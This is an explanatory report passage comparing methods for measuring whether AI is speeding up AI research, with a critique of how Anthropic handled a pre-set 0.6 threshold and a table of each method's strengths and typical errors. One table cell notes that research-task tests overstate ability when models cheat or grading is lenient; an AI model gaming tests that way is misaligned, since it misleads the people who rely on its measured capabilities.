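Deciding what each result will change is just as important. Anthropic set its 0.6 line before drawing its conclusion about Opus 4.6, but when the model scored above it, the company turned to a survey and still judged the risk very low. That may have been the right decision, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had announced beforehand what it would do about a score above 0.6.

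### The methods compared

Each method's reliability also changes as AI improves. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a popular programming test. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The table describes the methods as of the end of 2026.

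| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | Typical error | Strength of claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Which conditions would make the loop self-sustaining | Whether those conditions hold now | Ranges for the key inputs include both outcomes | Conditional: strong on the logic, weak on the numbers |
| Tests of research tasks | What a model can do when the goal is clear | Whether lacking that ability was holding research back | Too high if models cheat or grading is lenient; too low if elicitation is weak | Strong for a minimum level of ability, weak for ruling an ability out |
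| Randomised trials of uplift | How much AI changes the speed of particular people's work | The effect on a whole company | Too low, because people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most | Strong if participants follow the rules, which they now rarely do |
| Staff surveys | Where AI helps, and roughly whether it helps more than before | The true size of the uplift | Usually too high | Weak alone |
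| Code counts and shares of work | How much work has moved from people to AI | How valuable the work is, or whether research is faster | Too high if read as productivity | Moderate for changes in working habits, weak for uplift |
| Capability indexes | Which models are ahead, and whether the pace has changed | The cause, or progress on open-ended work | Two or three points per model, about two months of progress at the old pace | Moderate for a large change lasting a year or more |
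| Investigations inside companies | The likely causes of a speed-up | Whether the loop will sustain itself | Wide: METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was 1.3 to 3 | Moderate, but outsiders have to trust the investigators |
| Trend extrapolation | The date that follows from stated assumptions | Which level of ability amounts to full automation | Two years or more, from the choice of target and curve | Weak for a date, useful for comparing assumptions |
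| Experts and forecasters | The range of informed opinion and the reasons for it | The true probability of an event without precedent | Recently too slow on AI progress, with many forecasters making the same error | Weak for a precise probability, moderate for taking a possibility seriously |
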